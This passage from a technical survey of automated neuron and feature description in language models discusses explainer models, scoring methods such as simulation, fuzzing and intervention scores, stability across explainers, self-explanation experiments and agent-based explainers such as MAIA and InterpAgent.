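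One of these neurons had the description "days of the week". It fired on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The test is strict about cases like Philadelphia because it counts any activation above zero as firing, and a description of the neuron's main trigger may not be meant to cover faint responses. The lack of activation on "Thursday" is a clearer mismatch with the description.

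Huang and colleagues use a simple example to explain how such descriptions can get high simulation scores. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and has the description "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts in the simulation test all contain "2000", so only a random excerpt that contains "2001" can expose the mistake. If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of finding at least one among the five random ones is

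$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

so a description that is wrong about half of what it covers would keep a perfect score 199 times out of 200.

Some descriptions are worded in a way that leaves unclear which inputs they cover. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain "related to", and others name a broad category followed by a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". A reader cannot tell from this description whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. Anyone who tests the description has to decide this first, and the error rate depends on what they decide.

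### Swapping one neuron's activation

Huang and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts to see whether the model uses the neurons as described. While the model processed a base prompt $b$, they gave the neuron the activation $a(s)$ that it has on a source prompt $s$. The score is the share of prompt pairs for which the answer changes to match the source prompt:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr\big[\text{answer to } b \text{ with } a \text{ set to } a(s) \;=\; \text{answer to } s\big].$$

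This experiment went beyond the 300 neurons and used a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs, times and places, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's descriptions. The researchers devised tasks that depend on each concept, such as converting miles, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. They then ranked the neurons by how strongly GPT-4's descriptions and scores tied them to the concept, and swapped the top 1%, the top 6% and so on up to all of them. For comparison, they also swapped neurons chosen at random, and neurons that activated strongly on the concept and weakly on other tokens.

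On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as the random ones. Numbers were an exception, but even there descriptions were far worse than activations for choosing neurons. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

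Choosing neurons by their activations succeeds, which shows that smaller groups of neurons do carry these concepts. The descriptions' failure therefore isn't simply due to the information being spread thinly over the whole layer. GPT-4's descriptions are poor guides to which neurons belong to these groups, and using them to decide which weights to edit would work about as well as choosing at random. The evidence about any one neuron is weaker, since hundreds of others may carry the same information. All of the evidence comes from one fairly small model and one explainer's descriptions.

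Even a successful swap would leave some doubt. *Parasite Features* (2026) documents features that pass a causal test but, it argues, are not faithful, because the intervention works through a spurious pathway. It divides a feature into an input side, which sets its value for each input, and an output side, which determines how that value affects the result. A faithful account has to get both sides right.

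### Descriptions based on the output

A neuron's input and output behaviour can differ because separate weights control them. A neuron in a language model reads one or more directions from the activations it receives and writes another direction back. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares these weights and finds several kinds of neuron. Some detect a direction and add more of it. Depletion neurons detect a direction and subtract it, and orthogonal output neurons write in a direction unrelated to the ones they read. If a neuron detects signs that the word "review" is coming, an input-based description would be the same whether the neuron makes "review" more likely, makes it less likely or does neither.

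Gur-Arieh and colleagues get at the output side in two ways. The cheaper one, VocabProj, does not run the model at all. It starts from the vector $v_f$ that the neuron or SAE feature adds to the model's activations when it is active. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses at its last step to give every token in its vocabulary a score, produces

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f),$$

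where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling. The entries of $w$ show which tokens the feature would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a description from them.

TokenChange measures the effect instead of calculating it. It runs 32 random passages through the model twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. It then averages the change in every possible next token's score over all positions and passages. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most.

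VocabProj ignores everything that later layers do with a feature, so its tokens may have little to do with the feature's real effect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) shows this in Gemma 2 features. It scores how well a feature's projected tokens match the text that activates the feature (the input score) and the text the model generates when the feature is turned up (the output score). Features with high output scores steered the model well, while those with high input scores steered it poorly, even when they looked relevant to the intended concept.

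#### What combining the two sides gained

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the input and output sides of their descriptions separately. For the input side, Gemini 1.5 Pro read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output side, the target model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up to four different strengths. A judge model then compared these texts with two other sets, each produced by turning up a random other feature, and chose which of the three sets matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

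Input-based and output-based descriptions each usually scored higher on the test that matched them, often by as much as 15 to 30 points. Combining all three methods gave the best scores on both tests, with one exception. For Llama neurons, a method that generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest simulation score did slightly better on the input test. On Gemma 2, the combinations scored 6 to 10% higher than the best single method.

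When the researchers combined the methods, giving the explainer all the raw material at once worked better on the input test, and joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output test. Even the better results leave a lot unexplained. On the output test, the judge was correct about 66% of the time for SAE features in the residual stream, the running total of activations that all layers read and add to. For neurons and features in the MLP layers, where neurons sit, it was correct only 45 to 50% of the time.

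The researchers also read 100 pairs of descriptions of SAE features that had passed both tests. In 41% of the pairs, the input-based and output-based descriptions were similar. The usual input-based description would have been enough for these features, but identifying them required looking at the output. In 23% of the pairs, the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and in another 23% the output-based description was more general. The remaining 13% had no clear connection.

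Output-based descriptions can also cover features that had no description before. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma 2 features that Neuronpedia classed as dead because no text in its dataset activated them. They used the projected tokens and descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP ones. In 73% of these successes, the prompt was only a start-of-text marker and one token. Such prompts show that the features can fire, but give little evidence of whether they do so in ordinary use.

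Both methods describe a feature through the model's vocabulary, so they suit features that promote particular words but may work badly for a feature that tracks position in a sentence. Images have no such vocabulary, so *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a model that takes both images and text. It gives the model a blank image, strengthens one SAE feature in the part that processes images, and has the model describe the image. Combining this method with the feature's top-activating images improved the descriptions on four measures.

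### Scoring the effect of an intervention

Paulo and colleagues turned the output side into a score that they could compare with fuzzing. Their explainer, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sees ten prompts, each with the next tokens that became more likely when the researchers raised the feature's activation. It writes a short phrase such as "numbers". The target model then continues other prompts, once normally and once with the feature raised. A scorer reads each continuation and gives the probability that the phrase names something the text contains in amplified amounts. With $z$ for the phrase, $i$ for a continuation with the feature raised and $g$ for a normal one, the score is

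$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big],$$

averaged over prompts. For example, if the phrase has probability 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, it has become four times as likely, which is worth 2 bits.

Activating a feature too strongly could make the model repeat one word forever, and almost any description that named the word would then score well. To prevent this, the researchers adjust each feature's activation so that every intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities by about the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Real features with their own descriptions scored higher than both features of a random SAE and real features with shuffled descriptions, so the score depends on how well the description matches the feature's effect.

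Features that have poor input-based descriptions but do well under intervention scoring are those with a simple effect and a complicated trigger. One of them, in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, makes the model write words related to reputation. Its input-based description had a detection score of only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The feature fires wherever a word about reputation is likely to come next, and these places have little else in common. An explainer would have to work out much of what the model computes before that layer to describe the trigger, whereas it can describe the effect from a list of similar words.

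Across the features in that layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, and many features that looked uninterpretable from their inputs had effects that were easy to describe. This pattern holds mostly in later layers, which are closer to the output. In early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, because later layers transform the effect before it reaches a word. According to *automating interpretability with agents 2*, EleutherAI's Delphi software does not use the tokens that a feature promotes, so a standard run would give the reputation feature a weak input-based description and a low score, without indicating that a better description exists.

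### Right about the inputs, wrong about the role

An input-based description can also be accurate enough that nobody checks how the feature affects the model's output. One SAE feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B has the description "references to political events and milestones". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post by Gur-Arieh's team, lists the inputs that activate it most as "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". "Political" is a little too narrow for funerals, but the description is broadly accurate. The feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year", and appears to help the model complete phrases such as "election year" and "inauguration day". Someone who relied on the description might switch the feature off to stop the model from discussing elections, but the model would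 probably still discuss them and just be less likely to write "year" after "election".

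## What changes when the explainer model changes

Two explainers given the same excerpts and activations can write different descriptions. Researchers have been swapping explainers since 2023, at first to find out which model writes the best descriptions, and more recently to see how much a score depends on the explainer.

Changing the explainer model can change the wording of the descriptions, their average score, and the ranking of features from best to worst described. New wording does no harm if a reader would still make the same predictions from it. A higher average score suggests that one explainer is better, at least by the scorer's standard. A change in ranking is more worrying, because whether a feature appears to have a clear meaning then depends partly on the explainer.

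### Larger models, people and prompts

OpenAI found in 2023 that more capable explainers score higher on average. However, Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow, and even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than the contractors who worked for Bills and colleagues. An explainer's ability is also hard to separate from the effect of its prompt. The original prompt lists tokens with their activations, which is awkward to read and takes about four times as many tokens as the text alone. Lee and colleagues tried four more natural layouts. The most successful, called Summary, prints the excerpt as ordinary text and then lists the tokens that strongly activated the neuron. It shortened the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

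| Explainer | Simulation score, original prompt | Simulation score, Summary | Human rating, original prompt | Human rating, Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.096 | 0.125 | 3.49 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.121 | 0.124 | 4.37 | 4.40 |

The simulation scores are for randomly chosen neurons. The ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which description. GPT-4 has a clear lead in simulation with the original prompt, but not with Summary. The two explainers worked on separate samples of neurons, so small differences in the table mean little, but much of GPT-4's apparent advantage seems to have come from working better with a bad prompt.

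GPT-4 kept a small lead on neuron puzzles, which are 19 artificial activation patterns that OpenAI created to fit a known description. With Summary, the similarity between the explainer's answer and the correct one was 0.866 for GPT-4 and 0.850 for GPT-3.5. Puzzles are useful for comparing explainers because they need no simulator, but real neurons have no known correct description to compare against.

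Lee and colleagues also noticed that the choice of neurons can favour one prompt. In one test they used only neurons whose published descriptions, written by GPT-4 with the original prompt, had scored above 0.35. On these neurons, GPT-4 scored higher with the original prompt than with any of the four new ones. The original prompt had no such advantage on neurons chosen at random. A comparison of explainers could be biased in the same way if researchers used one explainer's scores to pick the "interpretable" neurons.

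The measured gap between explainer models also depends on the test text. Chen found a gap of 0.098 between the average scores of descriptions by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 on stored snippets. On natural text the gap was 0.062, more than a third smaller.

Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers wrote better descriptions of SAE features, but descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than those by the open model Llama 3.1 70B. Both scored about as well as a person's. Claude might have done better with a prompt designed for it. Changing Llama's prompt had little effect. Asking it to reason step by step left the median fuzzing score at 0.76, and hiding the activation values lowered it to 0.75, while random descriptions scored 0.51. Once an explainer is this good, the excerpts, the scorer and the feature probably limit the score more than the explainer does.

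### Training an explainer to score well

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce trained an explainer instead of looking for a better one. They wanted affordable descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the final cost was about 4.6 cents per neuron.

They first had GPT-4o-mini write 50 descriptions of each of 2,000 neurons, varying the number of top excerpts it saw (10 to 20) and the one worked example it was given. They scored all 50 with a small simulator they had trained for the purpose and kept the best. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions so that it would tend to write similar ones on the first attempt. For the published database, the fine-tuned model wrote 25 descriptions per neuron, and they again kept the one the simulator scored highest.

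Much of the gain comes from making many attempts at a description. Choi and colleagues show five descriptions, all from the same explainer, of a last-layer neuron that fires on the letters "ab" inside words such as "stab" and "LAB". One description lists such fragments and scores 0.86. Another mentions technical information and official documentation, the subject of some of the excerpts, and scores 0.01. The other three score between 0.04 and 0.28.

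Two descriptions of the same neuron from one explainer can differ about as much as descriptions from two different explainers could. An experiment that takes one description from each of two models therefore can't show whether a difference comes from the models or from random variation between attempts. Choi and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores, and they suspect this was because it made the 50 attempts more alike.

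After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini needed only 50 descriptions per neuron to reach the score that the original model reached with 150. Choi and colleagues then trained a much smaller explainer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the fine-tuned model's output, and it scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Size therefore matters less once an explainer has been trained for the task.

#### The human baseline

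Choi and colleagues also compared their explainer with a person. Four experts described a few neurons, and the one with the highest scores, who was also an author of the study, then spent six hours describing 100 more. The expert saw the same pool of excerpts as the explainer and could revise descriptions after checking the simulator's score. The best description for each neuron was then tested on new text.

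The explainer averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55. The simulator had been trained on automated descriptions, which could have given the explainer an advantage, so Choi and colleagues repeated the test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a simulator without that training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, but the explainer still led, scoring higher on 65 of the 100 neurons.

This result differs from OpenAI's and shows that human descriptions are no longer an upper limit for automated scores. It doesn't show that the model understood the neurons better, because the explainer had 25 attempts at each neuron and the expert made about three. The explainer had also learned from descriptions that scored well, whereas most people write descriptions for other people.

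An explainer trained on a score will also learn the score's weaknesses. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can learn links between wording and activations that people would not recognise, and then reward descriptions that are less clear to a human reader. Puri and colleagues later found that these descriptions had high simulation scores but low purity.

### The same features with two explainers

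Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether individual features keep their scores when the explainer model changes, which none of this early work had done. They took roughly 250 SAE features each from Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model about fifty times as large. For each feature, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini received the same ten top excerpts, with the activating tokens highlighted, and each wrote a description of one or two sentences. Gemini Flash then scored both sets of descriptions on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. The published simulation prompt specifies one number per text, not per token, so these simulation scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

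To measure stability, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

The first variance measures how much scores differ between features, and the second measures how much a single feature's score changes when something in the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's old score doesn't help predict its new one.

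Here is an invented example in which four explainers describe the same three features.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B | Explainer C | Explainer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Feature 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| ICC with A | | 0.95 | 0.64 | −1 |

For two explainers, a simple estimate of the ICC is $(V-W)/(V+W)$. Here $V$ is twice the variance of the features' average scores, and $W$ is the variance of the two scores within a feature, averaged over the features. With A and C, the features average 0.75, 0.75 and 0.30, so $V = 0.135$. The variances within the features are 0.045, 0.045 and 0, so $W = 0.03$ and the estimate is $0.105/0.165 \approx 0.64$. (Van der Ben and colleagues used a slightly different estimate for the explainer swap, which gives 0.95 for B and 0.60 for C.)

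Averages alone don't show whether B, C and D agree with A about which features are well described. B does agree with A, although its average is different. D ranks the features in the opposite order, even though its average, like C's, does not differ from A's.

The real averages barely changed. On Pythia-160M, the average simulation score was 0.74 with Gemini Flash as explainer and 0.75 with GPT-4o-mini. On Apertus-8B, the averages were 0.67 and 0.71. None of the other averages changed by more than 0.025. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions scored slightly higher in simulation even though Gemini Flash was the scorer, so these results show no sign that Gemini Flash scores its own descriptions higher.

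The ICCs varied much more. The first number in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording only | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |
| Text source | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
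| Random sample | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an ICC above 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor. Detection scores are therefore fairly consistent when the explainer changes, simulation scores are partly consistent, and fuzzing scores are hardly consistent at all. The uncertainty for fuzzing is so large that its true ICC could be zero on either model.

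The ICC can be low even when the scores move little. Nearly all the fuzzing scores in this experiment were close to 0.5, which is chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. When features' scores differ this little, even a small change can reorder them. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on fuzzing alone. Their result is at least a good reason not to use fuzzing to rank features on a test this small.

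#### New words or new content

In the "wording only" row, Gemini Flash paraphrased its own descriptions without changing their meaning. Comparing this row with the one above helps show what a new explainer changes. Paraphrasing barely changes the simulation scores, while a new explainer changes them much more, so the second explainer's descriptions must have different content, or at least a different emphasis, for many of the features. Paraphrasing lowers the fuzzing scores about as much as a new explainer does, so those scores give no evidence of a difference in content.

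Purity falls between the two. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases in a further test on Pythia-160M, the ICC for purity was 0.46 instead of 0.65, about the same as the 0.48 for a new explainer. The uncertainties overlap, but Gemini Flash may score its own phrasing more consistently than another model's. If so, part of the apparent disagreement between explainers comes from how the scorer handles an unfamiliar style.

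The experiment did not have the same explainer describe the same excerpts twice, which would have been a useful comparison. Choi and colleagues found that one model's descriptions varied, so some of the disagreement between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini would probably have appeared between two runs of either model.

GPT-4o-mini also tends to write longer descriptions, so van der Ben and colleagues repeated the swap with a limit of ten words per description. In simulation, the shorter descriptions scored lower than the longer ones on Apertus-8B, whichever model wrote them, and about the same on Pythia-160M.

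#### Which features come out on top

Researchers often want only the best-described features, for example to steer a model, so Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features under each explainer. For Pythia-160M, the overlaps they report correspond to six shared features for purity, four for simulation, three for fuzzing and one for detection. Two random sets of ten would share 0.4 features on average.

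Detection has the highest ICC but the smallest overlap, probably because its scores are coarse. Each score is based on ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so scores go up in steps of 0.05 and many features tie. Small differences then decide which of the tied features enter the top ten. A score can therefore be reliable enough to separate good descriptions from bad ones after the explainer changes, but not to pick the ten best.

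#### Text source and random sample

The last two rows of the table have lower ICCs than the explainer row in nearly every column. For the text source, van der Ben and colleagues took excerpts from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. For the random sample, they drew five sets of ten excerpts from the hundred that activated a feature most. The explainer wrote a new description each time, so these rows reflect changes in the descriptions as well as in the test.

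Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each factor. The choice of explainer accounted for 5 to 11%, depending on the score and the target model. The text source accounted for 23 to 60%, and the random sample for 8 to 63%. The type of SAE, which many published comparisons examine, accounted for 3% or less, except in detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 15%.

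These percentages depend on how different the alternatives were. Van der Ben and colleagues chose two small explainers of similar ability, while their text sources ranged from ordinary web pages to code. Swapping a weak explainer for a much stronger one would presumably have accounted for more. Some features also respond to one particular kind of text, so their scores should change when the text does. But the ICC was poor even between two collections of general web text, where this explanation doesn't apply.

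The average simulation scores for the five random samples differed more than luck with individual excerpts would explain, since that luck should largely cancel out over more than 200 features. The averages were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia-160M, and they followed almost the same pattern on Apertus-8B, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something common to all the features must have differed between the samples, perhaps the ranks from which the excerpts came, so the experiment may overstate how much ordinary random sampling matters. However, the ranking of features changed too, as the ten best by simulation score overlapped between samples no more than chance would predict.

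#### Similar words, different scores

Van der Ben and colleagues found that comparing the descriptions themselves doesn't work as a check for stability, though it would take less work. They turned each description into a vector and measured the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Descriptions by the two explainers had an average similarity of about 0.85, and paraphrases about 0.95.

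Two descriptions can have a similarity of 0.85 and completely different meanings. For one Apertus-8B feature, the explainer mentioned headings when given general web text, the passive voice when given Wikipedia, and assembly language when given code. These descriptions have nothing obvious in common, yet their average similarity was 0.81.

Even nearly identical descriptions can get different scores. For feature 2208 of Pythia-160M, all five random samples led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. Its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. The description can't explain this variation, which van der Ben and colleagues attribute to the test texts. By contrast, one feature had four quite different descriptions, one from each text source, but its simulation scores all lay between 0.68 and 0.82.

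So neither check can replace the other. Testing whether two explainers agree about a feature requires comparing what their descriptions predict on the same texts, ideally across more than one sample.

### Whether a model explains itself best

The explainers described so far all read text that activated a neuron or feature. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave their explainer the feature itself. They wanted to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can explain its own internal computations better than another model can.

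The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B as the target model. They took each SAE feature's direction, which is a vector, and put it into the explainer's input where a word's vector would normally go, within a question asking, for example, what the vector means at a given layer. They then trained the explainer to answer with the feature's description from Neuronpedia. The explainer's input never included the texts that activated the feature. When Llama-3.1-8B was also the explainer, they trained a copy of it and left the target unchanged.

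Different models may represent the same concept with different directions, so the direction for "weekday" in one may mean nothing in another. Li and colleagues therefore passed the vector through a linear map before giving it to Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model of similar size, or the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The map started out random and improved during training. For Llama-3.1-70B, they also tried a map fitted beforehand to bring the target's activations on ordinary web text as close as possible to the larger model's own.

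The test covered 1,550 features that had not appeared in the explainers' training. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how well each answer matched the published description, and a simulator scored the answers against real activations. The explainers also received two kinds of vector they had never trained on, a layer's whole activation vector and the difference between two such vectors.

| Explainer | Match with published description | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations | Simulation, differences |
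|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted map | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Nearest training feature | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.21 |

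The row for the nearest training feature shows a baseline that copies the description of the most similar feature in the training set. For the untrained Llama, the table shows the best of five attempts with the vector at different strengths.

Llama, the target model, explained itself better than either Qwen3-8B or a model almost nine times its size did. The gap with Qwen3-8B was largest for whole activations, where even an untrained Llama did better than the trained Qwen3-8B. Llama also learned faster. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final match with the published descriptions, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%.

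Explainers score higher in the match column when they agree with an earlier explainer, whose published descriptions were not always right. One feature activates on phrases like "rather than" and "not", but its published description mentions technical terms for computational processes. The trained Llama described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts. Li and colleagues read 100 answers that the judge had given a zero and blamed poor published descriptions for about 44 of them. Poor descriptions may also explain how trained explainers got slightly higher simulation scores than the published descriptions, which scored 0.43.

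#### Self-knowledge or compatible coordinates

Li and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of privileged access. For feature descriptions, though, a simpler explanation fits at least as well. The explainer has to turn a vector into words, which is easier if the vector is already in coordinates it uses.

Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B's features as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The two are different networks with the same architecture and very similar training. If self-knowledge were responsible, Llama-3.1-8B should have beaten its close relatives as well. When Li and colleagues ran both models on the same texts, their activations had a similarity of 97%. The Instruct version had a similarity of 85%, and its simulation scores were slightly lower. Qwen3-8B had a similarity of 0.1%, but this does not show whether it has the same concepts, because the measure compares the two networks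 coordinate by coordinate.

The results for the larger Llama support the same conclusion. The fitted map only translated the vectors and gave the model no information about what any feature means. With that map, the model's match with the published descriptions rose from 0.64 to 0.74, and its score on whole activations rose from 0.13 to 0.34, still well below the target's 0.50. A linear map may be too crude to align two networks of such different sizes, since the similarity was only 21% even after fitting. Self-knowledge could account for a small part of the remaining gap, but the results can be explained without it.

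Li and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the target. By the judge's rating, Gemma-2-9B's explanations of itself matched 0.43 of the published descriptions' content. Its instruction-tuned relative scored 0.57, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.34. So a relative that follows instructions better can explain a model better than the model can explain itself, provided that the two use nearly the same coordinates.

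Two other tasks give better evidence for privileged access, though not about neurons or features. In the first, Li and colleagues replaced some of the target's activations on a factual prompt with those from a prompt about another subject. The explainer had to predict whether the target's answer would change, and to what. Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B was right about Qwen3-8B 54% of the time. Qwen3-8B was still right 60% of the time when it did not receive the activation vector, so compatible coordinates can't account for that result.

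In the second task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint, and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without the hint. This task used no activation vectors. With Qwen3-8B as the target, Qwen3-8B predicted correctly 83% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58%. With Llama as the target, Llama predicted correctly 64% of the time and Qwen3-8B 57%.

A copy of the target can do well here by working out its own answer to the question and reporting it. This advantage over other models could reasonably be called self-knowledge, but a model could know what it would answer without being able to tell what any of its neurons respond to.

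A cleaner test for feature descriptions would scramble the coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B's own features before giving them to that model, so that it had to learn the map from scratch, as Qwen3-8B did. If its scores fell to Qwen3-8B's level, its advantage would have come from already knowing the coordinates. Any advantage that remained could be due to self-knowledge.

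## Explainers that run their own experiments

All the explainers described so far work from material that someone else selected. An agent, which is a language model that uses tools in a loop, can collect its own material. It proposes a description, writes texts to test it, runs them through the target model, reads the neuron's activations, and revises the description if the activations don't match it.

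For the invented weekday neuron, the one-shot explainer wrote "days of the week" and stopped there. An agent that starts from the same description writes texts that fit it, such as "We met on Friday" and "Friday was quiet", and controls that don't, such as "We met in France". The neuron's activation reaches 9 on "Friday" in the first text but only 1 in the second, so the description is too broad. The agent changes it to "days of the week after the word 'on'". It then tries other weekdays, to rule out a response to a single day, and other phrases with "on", such as "on Christmas Day". It stops when new results match the description or its budget runs out.

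An agent can easily find texts that fit a description but leave the neuron inactive, because it can use the description to write candidates. Triggers that the description omits are harder to find. The "buffer" feature in Gemma 2 9B also fires on the television series *Buffy*, and an agent whose first guess was "things that separate or protect" would have little reason to try text about the show. To find such triggers, the agent also has to search a large body of ordinary text.

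### MAIA and later agents

The best-known early agent of this kind is MAIA, which studies image networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues gave a model that handles both images and text a set of tools for finding the images that activate a neuron most, generating new images and editing existing ones. For example, MAIA could test whether the snowmobile-and-ski neuron detects sled dogs by editing the snow out of a picture of a husky and checking whether the neuron still fires.

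MAIA's ability to run its own experiments did not lead to better descriptions when Oikarinen and colleagues had people judge them. Its descriptions had an average correlation of 0.12 with the activations of 200 neurons, the same as those from Describe-and-Dissect, which uses language models to describe a neuron's top images but runs no such experiments. MAIA did better on one network and worse on the other, even though it used GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect used a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters. The weighted-sum method did best in the comparison, averaging 0.19.

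MAIA was also expensive and unreliable. It cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one network and $116 for 100 in the other, and its first run produced no description for roughly 10 and 20 of them, respectively. Like the other language-model method, it often gave descriptions that were too specific to fit the weaker activations. An agent can run experiments at any activation level, but it will probably learn little about weak activations if it bases all its guesses on the images that activate the neuron most.

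#### One loop in InterpAgent

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces InterpAgent, an agent that describes features in language models. It keeps several competing descriptions of a feature. For each one, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, and runs them through the target model. It then ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the gap between the two groups' activations, and averages the ranks. The measures with the worst results guide the next revision. Poor detection, for instance, suggests that the description is too broad.

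One of its cases is an SAE feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model. The one-shot description, "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", missed the main trigger, which is informal French. The first revision added the French, and the second described the feature as informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in technical troubleshooting. In a ranking of all five descriptions, where 1 is best, the one-shot description averaged 4.07, the first revision 2.28 and the second 1.92. The third and fourth revisions averaged 3.50 and 3.21, worse than the first two.

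For another feature, descriptions about code and equations, medical research, and scientific terms all did about equally well. InterpAgent marked the feature as polysemantic and reported these descriptions together. Reporting them all is more informative than confidently giving just one, though they could also have tied because all of them were poor.

#### The gain over one attempt

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often one of up to four revisions ranked above the same model's one-shot description. A revision came first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini.

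These percentages should be compared with 80%, because four revisions were competing with one original. A revision would come first that often if all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently. Gemini's result is almost exactly 80%, and Claude's is too close to it for a sample of 60 to show a difference. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot description won nearly twice as often as the 20% expected from an even split.

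The revisions probably don't vary independently, though. The four French ones are very similar, and near-copies tend to win or lose together. If all four revisions were copies of each other, the original would win half the time at equal quality, rather than a fifth of the time, so there may still be a real improvement in the Claude and Gemini results. A better control would give the one-shot explainer five attempts too, since Choi and colleagues got much of their gain by keeping the best of many one-shot descriptions.

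One of the seven measures, InterpAgent's fuzzing test, is also questionable. It marks one or two random tokens in a text that activates the feature, and gives the description credit if the scorer judges that these tokens caused the activation. Random tokens usually didn't cause it, so the test can reward a wrong answer.

Nearly all of these results concern SAE features, but *NeuronScope* (2026) described neurons in three open language models. It used several cooperating agents that revised their descriptions after reading activations. The final descriptions correlated better with the neurons' activations than those from single-pass methods did. *NeuronScope* also describes a neuron's different meanings separately, so the extra descriptions may account for some of the gain.

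### Goodfire's study of Qwen neurons

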